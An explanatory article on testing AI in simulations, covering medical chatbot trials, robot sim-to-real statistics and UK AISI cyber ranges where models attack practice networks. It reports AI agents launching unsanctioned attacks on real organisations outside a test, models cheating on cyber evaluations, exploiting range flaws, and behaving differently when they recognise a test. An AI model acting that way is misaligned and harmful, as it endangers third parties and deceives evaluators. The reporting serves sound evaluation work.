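# Testing AI in simulated cyber, medical and military environments, and how faithful the simulations need to be

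## What are simulated test environments, and why is AI tested in them?

A simulated test environment imitates the setting in which an AI system will later work. Engineers build one to watch the system act, and fail, before anything real depends on it. In computer security, it is usually a practice network. In medicine, it may be an actor playing a patient or a computer model of an organ, and armed forces use flight simulators and wargames. People learnt in such environments long before AI did. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and medical students sit examinations with actors. AI developers and government testers have adopted much of that practice and had to rebuild parts of it.

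The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimated that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours. It then had language models attack the network as agents, choosing and carrying out their own actions over many steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

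In medicine, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses. Trained actors played patients from 159 written cases over live text chat. Each case went once to AMIE and once to one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order, and the actors did not know which they were talking to. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 scales. However, primary care physicians seldom consult by live text chat, and Tu and colleagues warn against taking the result as representative of usual practice.

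When engineers test an autopilot in a flight simulator, a set of equations replaces the aircraft. The simulator sends the autopilot computed readings of speed, height and attitude, and the autopilot sends back commands for the control surfaces. Many times a second, the simulator calculates where those commands would put the aircraft. If the simulated aircraft crashes, no real aircraft is damaged, and the engineers can restart the program.

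### Why testers do not begin with the real setting

An obvious reason to test AI in a simulation is to avoid harm. An agent that attacks a live hospital network may shut it down, and a patient may die if a chatbot misses a heart attack. Simulation lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* describes an AISI evaluation in which two models took unsanctioned action in 19 instances, including attacks on real people and organisations outside the test. AISI knew of no real-world harm from these actions.

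The events that matter most are also often rare. Tu and colleagues had transcripts of 98,919 real medical conversations, held by more than 1,000 American clinicians over ten years, that covered 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. Their simulated consultations covered 5,230 conditions. Designers can simulate a rare disease or a double engine failure as often as they like, but the frequencies then reflect their choices rather than how often these events really occur. Most of the work in primary care is ruling disease out, yet only ten of the 159 cases in the AMIE test were written mainly to describe patients with no new worrying diagnosis. A chatbot that tends to overdiagnose would therefore do better in such a test than in a clinic.

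Designers also know the right answers, because they put them there. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and its organisers planted 70 flaws in the code. The seven finalist teams found 54 of them and patched 43, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. Nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains, so testers can't work out what share of them an AI system has missed.

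A single test run can be cheap, but building the simulated network is harder. On AISI's harder practice network, Zero Energy, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own designs, Ghanem (2025) suggests that good imitations of company networks are scarce partly because the people who can build them are busy defending the real ones.

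Simulated environments also let testers repeat a test. An attack changes a live network, and its defenders learn from it, but testers can return a practice network to its starting state and run the attack again. In a later AMIE study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, actors went through each case twice, once with the chatbot and once with a physician, over three visits each time. Having two consultations on the same case also lets researchers find out why one party did better. Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations, and its diagnoses from those were about as good as the ones from its own consultations. The physicians had drawn out much the same information, so AMIE's advantage therefore came from interpreting the answers. An AI system can still act differently each time the environment is reset. *AgentCyberRange*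 (2026), an open set of practice networks for testing AI attackers, found high variance between runs, which is a reason to run a test many times rather than trust a single result.

### From abstract model to live trial

Test environments differ in how much of the real system they contain. A wargame usually contains very little. It is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in an invented conflict, and rules or a referee determine the consequences. It may have a rule for what happens when someone fires a missile but no model of the missile itself.

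A simulation uses a software model, rather than the real system's components, to compute what would happen. In a simulated network, the program can handle a break-in by looking up that kind of attack's chance of success in a table, drawing a random number to decide whether it succeeds, and marking the machine as compromised if it does. Researchers often fill such a network with red agents that attack, blue agents that defend, and green agents that act as ordinary users, whose harmless activity the blue agents must distinguish from attacks. The simulation runs fast enough for millions of rounds, but it cannot show whether an attack would work on a real machine.

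Emulation runs real operating systems and programs on virtual machines, which are computers imitated in software, so an attack succeeds only if the program really has the flaw it targets. A cyber range is an isolated network, usually of virtual machines, built for practising or testing attack and defence. AISI puts its virtual machines on dedicated physical servers. Ghanem explains that containers, the lighter packages in which most hacking puzzles run, make it hard to include Windows machines or realistic monitoring.

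Even emulated systems differ from the originals. Zero Energy's builders switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Help Net Security reports that a configuration mistake in the range's router also gave the models a shortcut to the inner servers. A test environment can have weaknesses its designers didn't intend, which an AI agent may find.

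A simulated patient is an actor or a language model that plays a patient from a written case. The language model counts as a simulation, while using an actor is closer to testing in a clinic because a real person is typing and only the illness is invented.

Staging systems are near-copies of live systems, on which companies try out changes before they reach users. AISI spent two weeks running several models against a staging version of its own research platform. The tests uncovered a previously unknown fault in the cloud set-up that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The only more realistic test is a live trial, with real patients, aircraft or networks and usually a person ready to step in.

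### What makes a model a digital twin

A digital twin is a model of one particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system. The term came out of planning work at NASA around 2010, and vendors now apply it widely. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a twin must mimic the structure, context and behaviour of a system, take in data from that system as it changes, make predictions, and inform decisions. Information must flow both ways between the twin and the system. For a cancer patient, each new scan could update a model of the tumour, which would shape the next stage of treatment, and the following scan would correct the model again.

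By this standard, a flight simulator for a type of aircraft is an ordinary simulation, however detailed its equations. It becomes a twin only if engineers tie it to one airframe, feed it that airframe's sensor readings and use its predictions to make decisions, such as when to replace a part. LIMSWiki's *Digital twin* reports that the firm LNS Research uses a broader definition, which counts any executable virtual model of a physical system as a twin. It also reports that researchers at Britain's National Physical Laboratory object to this definition because it includes models that nobody updates with measurements. Under the broader definition, a vendor can sell a model of a factory as a twin without ever connecting it to the factory.

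The difference matters to anyone who tests AI on such a model. A pump wears and a tumour grows, so a model that was accurate in January may be wrong by June. Updating the model helps, but makes it harder to validate, that is, to check against evidence from the real system for a stated purpose. The National Academies point out that a twin may need repeated validation because both the model and its counterpart keep changing.

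### What the test is for

Some tests measure what a system can do at all. In these tests, one success in ten attempts may be enough to worry about, and the obstacles are the most important part to make realistic. The Last Ones had no active defender, meaning a person or program that detects and responds to an attack while it is under way, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems to which it already had access. The model failed on a second range, which imitated industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the result does not establish that it is bad at attacking industrial machinery.

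A hospital that wants to use a diagnostic chatbot needs to know how reliable it is, so the mix of test cases has to resemble the mix the hospital will see. The shortage of healthy patients in the AMIE test matters little for a claim about what AMIE can do, but it seriously weakens any estimate of how often AMIE would be right in a doctor's surgery. Requiring reliability also changes the numbers. AISI estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80 per cent, and a task that a model completes only half the time falls short of that threshold.

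Other tests examine what a system does when it could cause harm but nobody has told it to. The simulated network can be technically crude, but the system must have no reason to treat the situation as an exercise. AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, testers learn little about how it behaves elsewhere.

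A set-up that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another. For the Zero Energy runs, AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which was sensible for finding the upper limit of their skill. But AISI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

### Training in a simulator and testing in one

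Developers also use simulators to train AI systems, and AMIE was both trained and tested in simulation. During training, copies of the model played the patient, the doctor and a moderator, while another copy criticised the doctor's performance. Each round produced 11,686 conversations. Because the patient's disease was known from the start, the developers could automatically discard conversations in which the doctor missed it. They trained the next version of AMIE on the rest. The main test used human actors instead.

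It is important to test a system outside the simulator it trained in, because it learns the simulator's quirks along with the task, and a test in the same simulator rewards it for both. AMIE's developers required every practice conversation to end with a diagnosis and a plan, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic for some conditions. A test with another copy of AMIE playing the patient would be unlikely to expose a habit learnt that way. A training simulator can be wrong in many respects and still teach something useful, as long as somebody checks the result elsewhere. That check is often done in a test simulator, whose errors directly affect the conclusions drawn about the system.

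Many cyber ranges were first built to train people, which raises a similar difficulty. Ghanem finds that these ranges often restrict what the player can do, to teach them about one weakness. A real intruder has to explore, follow false leads and abandon routes that go nowhere, and an agent that does well in a training range has given little evidence that it can do this.

### Fidelity and the sim-to-real gap

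Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real setting in a stated respect. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025) argue in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* that fidelity cannot be given a value until someone specifies the conditions. Their example is the school physics shortcut of replacing sin(*x*) with *x*. The shortcut is within 1 per cent of the true value for angles up to about 14 degrees (0.24 radians), but about 19 per cent too high at 57 degrees (1 radian). Its fidelity therefore cannot be stated without a range of angles and a tolerable error.

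They add that a model can only be compared with a referent, not with reality as a whole. A referent is the best available knowledge about the real system, such as a set of flight-test measurements. The fidelity score therefore doesn't cover anything missing from the referent.

Accuracy is also different from usefulness. Taylor and colleagues borrow the example of two models that predict coin tosses, one right half the time and the other only 20 per cent of the time. The second is more informative because anyone who knows its record can reverse its predictions and be right 80 per cent of the time. Similarly, a simulator that doubles every system's score can still guide a decision if its users know about the doubling, but one whose errors follow no pattern cannot.

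A simulation can match its original in roughly three ways. Physical fidelity is how closely it matches what the system under test would see, hear and handle in the real setting. Functional fidelity is how closely the environment's responses to actions match those of the real one, and behavioural fidelity is how closely the people in it act as real people do. A simulation can be high in one kind of fidelity and low in another. Zero Energy's functional fidelity was largely high because it ran real Windows software, but it had no real users and no security staff to respond. The AMIE consultations lacked voices and faces, which may have put the physicians at an unfair disadvantage, but the actors' answers depended on the questions, as a patient's would.

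The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system performs in simulation and in the real setting, and transfer is the extent to which its performance carries over. An AI can do better or worse in simulation than it would in the real setting. Missing defenders make a practice network easier to attack than most real ones. But Zero Energy was also small and tidy, without the old, half-forgotten machines that accumulate in a working company and could give an attacker more openings.

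## How can one tell whether a simulation predicts the real result?

Testers can find out whether a simulation predicts real performance by running the same AI systems in both settings and comparing the scores. A simulation may get the level of a score right, so that a system that succeeds 60 per cent of the time in simulation does so about 60 per cent of the time in reality. It may get the order of several systems right, so that the best in simulation is also the best in reality. It may also get the effect of a change right, so that a modification worth ten points in simulation is worth about ten in reality. A simulation can do one of these well and another badly, as in these invented results:

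| Agent | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 20% |
| C with a longer time limit | 75% | 22% |

The simulation puts the four rows in the right order and gets the gap between A and B exactly right. But it overstates every agent's success rate by at least 40 points. It also overstates the benefit of the longer time limit, which adds 15 points in simulation and only 2 in reality. A buyer choosing between A and B could rely on this simulation, but it would mislead a buyer who needs an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time, or a developer deciding whether the extra time is worthwhile.

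### Running the same systems in both settings

Much of the work on measuring this agreement comes from robotics, where researchers can run the same program on a simulated robot and a real one. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) compared nine programs for steering a small wheeled robot to a given point in a room with cardboard obstacles. They made a 3D scan of the room and loaded it into Habitat, a simulator used in a public competition that year. Each program attempted the same routes in the real room and in the simulator, 45 times in each. The real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones less than a minute.

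Kadian and colleagues summarised the agreement with a sim-to-real correlation coefficient, the Pearson correlation between the programs' simulated and real scores. It equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, and is close to 0 if the simulated scores are no guide to the real ones. With settings much like the competition's, the correlation for success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the programs succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. The correlation was higher, at 0.60, for a score that also rewards short routes, but 9 of the 36 pairs of programs were still in the wrong order in simulation.

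One cause was a flaw in the simulator that the programs had learnt to exploit. The simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, and the scoring treated this as a short cut through the wall. The real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. Kadian and colleagues tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with various amounts of random error in the robot's movements. Turning sliding off and leaving out the random error raised the correlation for success to 0.844 and cut the number of pairs in the wrong order to 5. The random error was meant to imitate the imprecise movements of real robots, but the simulator predicted better without it. The researchers suspect that it did not match the real robot's imprecision.

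The figure of 0.844 is probably too high, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the best result on the same nine programs used to calculate it. With only nine programs, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval is also wide, running from about 0.41 to 0.97 even before accounting for the tuning.

Their scores also show how well the simulator predicted the effect of a change in training. Some of the programs had trained with random movement error at half strength and others at full strength. On the real robot, full strength raised the route score by 0.11 to 0.15, depending on the robot's sensors. In the simulator, it raised the score by 0.17 to 0.38 with sliding on and by 0.09 to 0.21 with sliding off. Both versions of the simulator correctly predicted an improvement, but the one with sliding on could exaggerate it almost threefold.

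Models that score higher on a simulated test can tend to do worse in reality. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared several vision models' performance on real robots with their scores on CortexBench, an existing set of simulated tests. The correlation was −0.475. When the researchers built a simulation to match the conditions of their real experiments, the correlation was 0.895.

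The correlation doesn't measure whether the simulated scores are close to the real ones. A simulator that halved every score would have a perfect correlation of 1. In the invented table above, the correlation is 0.89, although the simulation overstates the benefit of the longer time limit more than sevenfold. The correlation also doesn't show how far apart the real scores are when the simulator ranks two programs in the wrong order. *SimFoundry* (2026), which describes a system for building simulated scenes for robots, therefore also reports a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each robot program, this measure takes the largest real difference in score between that program and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all the programs. If the invented simulation had swapped the scores of A and B, which differ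 by 10 points in reality, A and B would each count as 10 and the other two rows as 0, for an average of 5 points.

### How small errors add up

Testing whole systems in reality is slow, so a developer might prefer to check the simulation one step at a time. But small errors can add up over a long task.

Suppose that, for any action in any situation, the simulation's probabilities for what happens next differ from the real ones by at most ε. This difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. If ε is 1 per cent, an attack that works half the time in reality works between 49 and 51 per cent of the time in simulation.

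The two sets of probabilities then overlap by at least 1 − ε. One can therefore imagine running the simulation and the real system side by side, from the same starting point, so that each step comes out the same in both with a probability of at least 1 − ε. As long as the two runs stay together, the agent sees the same things and acts in the same way. After *H* steps they are still together with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*H*. Runs that stay together to the end either both succeed or both fail, so only the others can make the success rates differ:

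difference in success rate ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^*H*

The Last Ones has 32 steps, so with ε at 1 per cent the limit is 27.5 percentage points. But each step is a stage of an attack and may take an agent many commands. If the simulation could be wrong by 1 per cent at every command, the limit over 500 commands would be more than 99 points, which rules out almost nothing.

This is a worst case. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the minimum overlap that must remain after each step and construct an example that reaches that minimum. In one version of their example, the agent stays in a good state forever. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of falling into a bad state from which it can't return. Similarly, a simulated network might have a 1 per cent chance of permanently ejecting an attacker at each step, while the real network never does.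 An otherwise faultless 32-step attack would then succeed every time in reality but only 72.5 per cent of the time in simulation. Most errors do less damage, because some make the task easier and others harder, and an agent can often retry a command that failed.

The argument is related to the simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, prove that if a model's probabilities and rewards are close enough to the real ones, any way of acting will earn nearly the same reward in the model as in reality over a given number of steps. Longer tasks require a closer match. In their version for average reward per step, the permitted error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, so a task twice as long needs a model four times as accurate. Lobel and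 Parr point out that the usual proofs of the lemma are too pessimistic because they count the same lost probability more than once. For example, adding up 32 errors of 1 per cent would give 32 percentage points rather than 27.5.

The error can double when a developer uses the simulation to choose between systems. The simulation may underrate the best system by up to 27.5 points and overrate another by as much, so the developer could pick a system that is as much as 55 points worse in reality than the best one available.

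The value of ε is also hard to determine, because it has to hold in every situation the agent might reach, and one missing feature can make it large. If the real network has a defender who cuts the attacker off at the tenth step and the simulated network does not, perfect accuracy at the other 31 steps will not help. Measuring ε also requires data from the real system, even when the simulation is checked step by step.

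### Adding simulated runs to a few real trials

Testers who can afford only a few real trials can use simulation to get more out of them. Suppose they run a delivery robot on 20 real routes, simulate the same 20 routes, and then simulate 2,000 others. They start with the average real score on the 20 routes. They then compare the simulated scores on those routes with the simulated scores on the other 2,000. If the 20 were easier than average in simulation, they were probably easier in reality too, and the testers lower their estimate accordingly. Statisticians call this the method of control variates:

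estimate = real average on the *n* paired cases + β × (simulated average on the *N* further cases − simulated average on the *n* paired cases)

The weight β sets how much the testers rely on the simulation. The estimate is unaffected if the simulator is wrong by the same amount on every route. For example, if it overrates every route by 30 points, both simulated averages are 30 points too high and the difference between them stays the same. However, the 20 real routes and the 2,000 simulated ones must come from the same mix of routes, or the correction will introduce an error.

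With real trials alone, the variance of the estimate is σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of the real scores from one case to another. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best choice of β it falls to

σ²/*n* × [1 − ρ²*N*/(*N* + *n*)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the simulated and real scores across cases. If ρ is 0.9, 20 paired cases and 2,000 further simulated ones give an estimate about as precise as 101 real trials would. If the robot succeeds about half the time, the standard error of its estimated success rate drops from 11 percentage points to 5. If ρ is 0.5, the same number of cases matches only about 27 real trials. More simulations would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would match only 105 real trials in the first case and still about 27 in the second. To improve the estimate further, the testers would have to run more real trials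 or find a simulator whose scores correlate better with the real ones.

This correlation, ρ, compares individual cases for a single system, whereas the one Kadian and colleagues measured compares the average scores of several systems. A simulator could rank robots correctly without predicting which routes a particular robot will fail on.

Luo and colleagues also suggest raising ρ by training a model on some of the paired cases to predict the real score from the simulated score and the features of the case. The model's predictions then replace the raw simulated scores, but the cases used for training can't also count towards the estimate.

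The formula assumes the testers know the variance and the correlation, but a small number of pairs gives them only rough estimates of both. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, warn that confidence intervals from control variates may then miss the true value more often than they should. Their method, SureSim, corrects the simulated average by the average difference between real and simulated scores on the paired cases. The interval is valid for any number of trials if the scores have a known minimum and maximum and the testers draw the cases at random from the mix they care about.

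SureSim was tested on a robot arm that had learnt to put a tomato on a plate and then had to do the same with other objects, most of them toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials, up to 700 further simulations and a correlation of 0.72, SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by just over a quarter. The formula above predicts a reduction of nearly half. Part of the difference arises because the guarantee requires more real trials, and part because SureSim always gives the simulation full weight instead of choosing the best β.

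Results for the second robot program show how much ρ depends on the choice of cases. When objects could start in any of four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim saved about a fifth of the real trials. Without the hardest position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and SureSim saved no real trials, although the robot and the simulator were the same. The program did well from the other three positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences in its performance. A developer therefore can't measure a simulator's correlation once and quote it for every later test.

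Chance also lowers the correlation. A program that makes random choices may succeed in one run and fail in the next from the same starting point, so testers learn little from pairing one real run with one simulated run. Badithela and colleagues dealt with this by averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real starting position. Testers would probably need to do something similar to pair results from language-model agents.

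*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since applied the same approach to robot tasks that need fine movements. But all of these methods estimate an average, and Luo and colleagues stress that measuring rare, extreme failures is a separate task. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs will probably not appear in 20 real trials, and it won't appear in the 2,000 simulated trials either if the simulator lacks whatever causes it.

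### Language-model agents

Fewer measurements of this kind exist for language-model agents. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose borrowing methods from robotics. They measure the sim-to-real gap by the level of the score alone and divide its causes into four kinds. An agent may see different things in reality, such as users' typing errors. It may have different actions available, for example when several of its software tools look alike. Its actions may have different results, because real services time out or return incomplete answers. Finally, the test may reward something other than what matters in use, for example by counting correct answers and ignoring their cost. In these terms, the missing defenders in The Last Ones change the results of actions, and the lack of a penalty for setting off alarms changes the reward.

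Their main example is an earlier study of tool calls, the structured requests that an agent sends to other programs. GPT-5 made errors in 13.5 per cent of its tool calls when users wrote in English and 28.5 per cent when they wrote in Chinese. The models often interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but copied Chinese words into fields that required English ones. GPT-5 ranked fourth of five models in English and first in Chinese, so a developer who tested only in English would have chosen the wrong model for Chinese users. Both error rates come from tests, so they show how a gap could arise but not how large it is for agents in actual use.

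Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) report in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* that there is no agreed way to quantify a cyber environment's fidelity. They trained attacking agents in one simulator and ran them in another without retraining. One version won 99.1 per cent of the time in the first simulator and 47.4 per cent in the second, while another won 60.5 and 45.2 per cent. The first version scored higher in both, but its lead shrank from almost 39 percentage points to about 2, which they regard as a tie. Since both environments were simulators, the experiment can't show which set of scores is closer to what would happen on a real network.

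### When there are no real results

All of these measures need results from the real setting. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) suggests using offline replay error when engineers can't run a new program on a real robot. They give the simulator a series of actions that a real robot once took and measure how much the simulator's predictions differ from what the robot did. This needs no new real runs, but it does need a recording, and it tests the simulator only on the recorded actions.

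A developer could also measure the correlation on older systems and assume that it holds for the next one, which is reasonable if the new system works in much the same way. The assumption fails if the new system exploits a flaw in the simulation that older systems missed, as some of the navigation programs did when they learnt to slide along walls.

Testers can sometimes compare a simulator with a more realistic test environment instead of the real one. Swedish researchers, for example, ran the same defensive agents in a simulator and on a cyber range. The correlation then shows how well the simulator predicts results on the range, but not how well the range predicts results on a working network. For a war that has not happened, there is no such substitute and no real outcome to pair with the wargame's, so testers cannot calculate the gap, the correlation or the ranking errors.

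## How are cyber ranges for AI attackers built, and what have models done in them?

Most of the evidence about AI attackers comes from practice networks rather than real ones, so its value depends on how testers build the networks and run the tests. AISI began with capture-the-flag puzzles, which are simpler. The player connects to a computer with a deliberate weakness and looks for the flag, a hidden string of characters. A program can mark the answer by comparing it with the flag. Puzzles from public competitions also come with entrants' solving times, which testers can use as a human benchmark. But Ghanem points out that competitors publish their solutions, so a model may have been trained on them. AISI used some public puzzles and commissioned others to match the attacks it was worried about.

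### Why puzzles were no longer enough

Ghanem's main complaint is that the puzzles are unrealistic. They usually lack Windows machines and monitoring, and they typically have few false trails. A typical puzzle has only a handful of containers that can all reach one another, so the player can quickly map them all. Real attacks also involve a lot of dull searching, which competition designers leave out because nobody would do it for fun. Ghanem wants to measure how models handle this work because it is probably one of the bottlenecks where models differ from people.

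Puzzles also test one skill at a time. According to AISI, a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours to weeks. A model could be good at each step and still lose track of what to do next.

By 2026, the strongest models were also solving too many of the puzzles. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes a set of self-contained tasks, six of which would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

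### Building a range

The parts of a range have to fit together as they would in a real network. Ghanem says designers need firewalls to separate these parts, machines with different operating systems, and monitoring tools that show whether the agent would have set off an alarm. They also have to spread information sensibly around the network. For example, a document on one machine might describe servers in another part of the company, and a good attacker would use that information later. Some tools generate ranges automatically by combining ready-made weaknesses, but Ghanem finds it hard to create such links without designing the range as a whole.

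Designers can also check whether the agent changed how a system behaves, rather than whether it found a hidden string. In an industrial range, for example, they can simulate the controller that runs a piece of machinery and see whether the agent changes what the controller does.

AISI credits SpecterOps (2026), an American security company, with designing and building the ranges AISI used for its first published results. SpecterOps advertises its ranges as a challenge for experienced security professionals and says they are much larger and more complex than capture-the-flag puzzles.

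### Running a test

AISI's first ranges start the agent inside the network, as though somebody had already broken in. Ghanem says there is already good evidence of the danger from tricks such as fraudulent emails, and his team prefers to work on other parts of an attack. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often a model could get into a company.

The testers give the model a goal, such as taking over the whole network, and a machine to work from. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to that machine and returns the output. The model reads the output, chooses another command, and continues until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget.

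Testers set the budget in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The budget covers both what the model reads and what it writes, so a long attack uses it up quickly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI lets a model keep working after its record of the attack has grown too long to read at once. The model writes a summary that replaces the earlier part of the record. In the paper's main experiments, this happened whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. If the same rule applied on the ranges, a budget of 100 million tokens would allow about 770 commands with the record at its longest, and more when it was shorter.

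The choice of budget has a large effect on the score. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's first paper on its ranges, reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent. The relationship was roughly log-linear, which means that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. A line through those two averages gives

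average steps ≈ 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 10 million)

so each doubling was worth about 1.9 steps. On this pattern, a billion tokens would take the model to about 22 of the 32 steps. AISI's published runs stopped at 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point.

A model that fails may therefore only have run out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores at a range of token budgets, to show what attackers with different levels of funding could do. They also find that newer models tend to make better use of large budgets, so comparing two generations of models on a small budget can miss much of the improvement.

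AISI also repeats each test, usually five or ten times at the full budget, but even ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model finishes 3 of 10 runs, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from 7 to 65 per cent.

Testers learn more from each run by counting the steps the model completes, because this separates a model that nearly finished from one that never started. During the run, they tell the model only whether it has finished the whole task, so it gets no hints from its partial score. They also need to read the record of what the model did, because a score alone may not show whether it carried out the attack or found a way around it. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

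### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In The Last Ones, the attacker has to progress from exploring a company's network to controlling all of it. AISI's first paper covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run, with a larger token budget, reached 22 steps.

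Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across ten runs. Three runs completed the attack, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, a little over halfway.

The number of steps completed is a poor measure of how much work is left, however. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps (69 per cent), but the paper estimates that these would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43 per cent). The remaining ten steps would take the expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes each for the 22 that the model completed.

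The paper gives 14 hours as the time a human would need to complete the attack, while AISI's April post on Mythos Preview gives 20. Both figures are estimates, not the recorded time of a person who completed it. The difference doesn't affect which model did best, but it does affect any estimate of how many hours of expert work a model can replace.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. In the May results, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version may well be better than the earlier one, but these runs alone don't establish that. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time.

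The Cooling Tower results are clearer evidence of improvement. This range imitates an industrial site, where the attacker has to get through an ordinary office network to reach the equipment that controls physical machinery. It has only 7 steps, but the most recent models in AISI's first paper completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4, and none got past the third. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part. The newer version finished the whole range, including the industrial part, in 3 of 10 attempts.

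Both ranges had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending them. In April, AISI had warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models, and said it would build harder ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI published the results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

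Help Net Security describes the set-up in most detail. Zero Energy has three separate systems running Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions on a Windows network. The office, management and research each have their own, so an intruder who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software on the machines looks for malicious activity.

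AISI told the models to obtain the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. This hash could be reused as a credential, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and AISI gave them no hints.

The most important difference from the earlier ranges is that the designers tried to secure the network instead of planting a route to the goal, and left the models to find whatever they had missed. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* cites a summary saying that the NCSC's review found no complete route. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models lacked the skill or the network had no way in. A success is easier to interpret, because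 the model had no planted route to follow.

AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so the token budget for The Last Ones would have been enough for at least half of its runs.

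Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learnt from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. The design of the range may explain part of the change, since a model that can follow a planted route has less need to do this kind of research. But GPT-5.6 Sol also faced a network without a planted route, and it did not come close to a solution that AISI could count.

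### What the Zero Energy result leaves out

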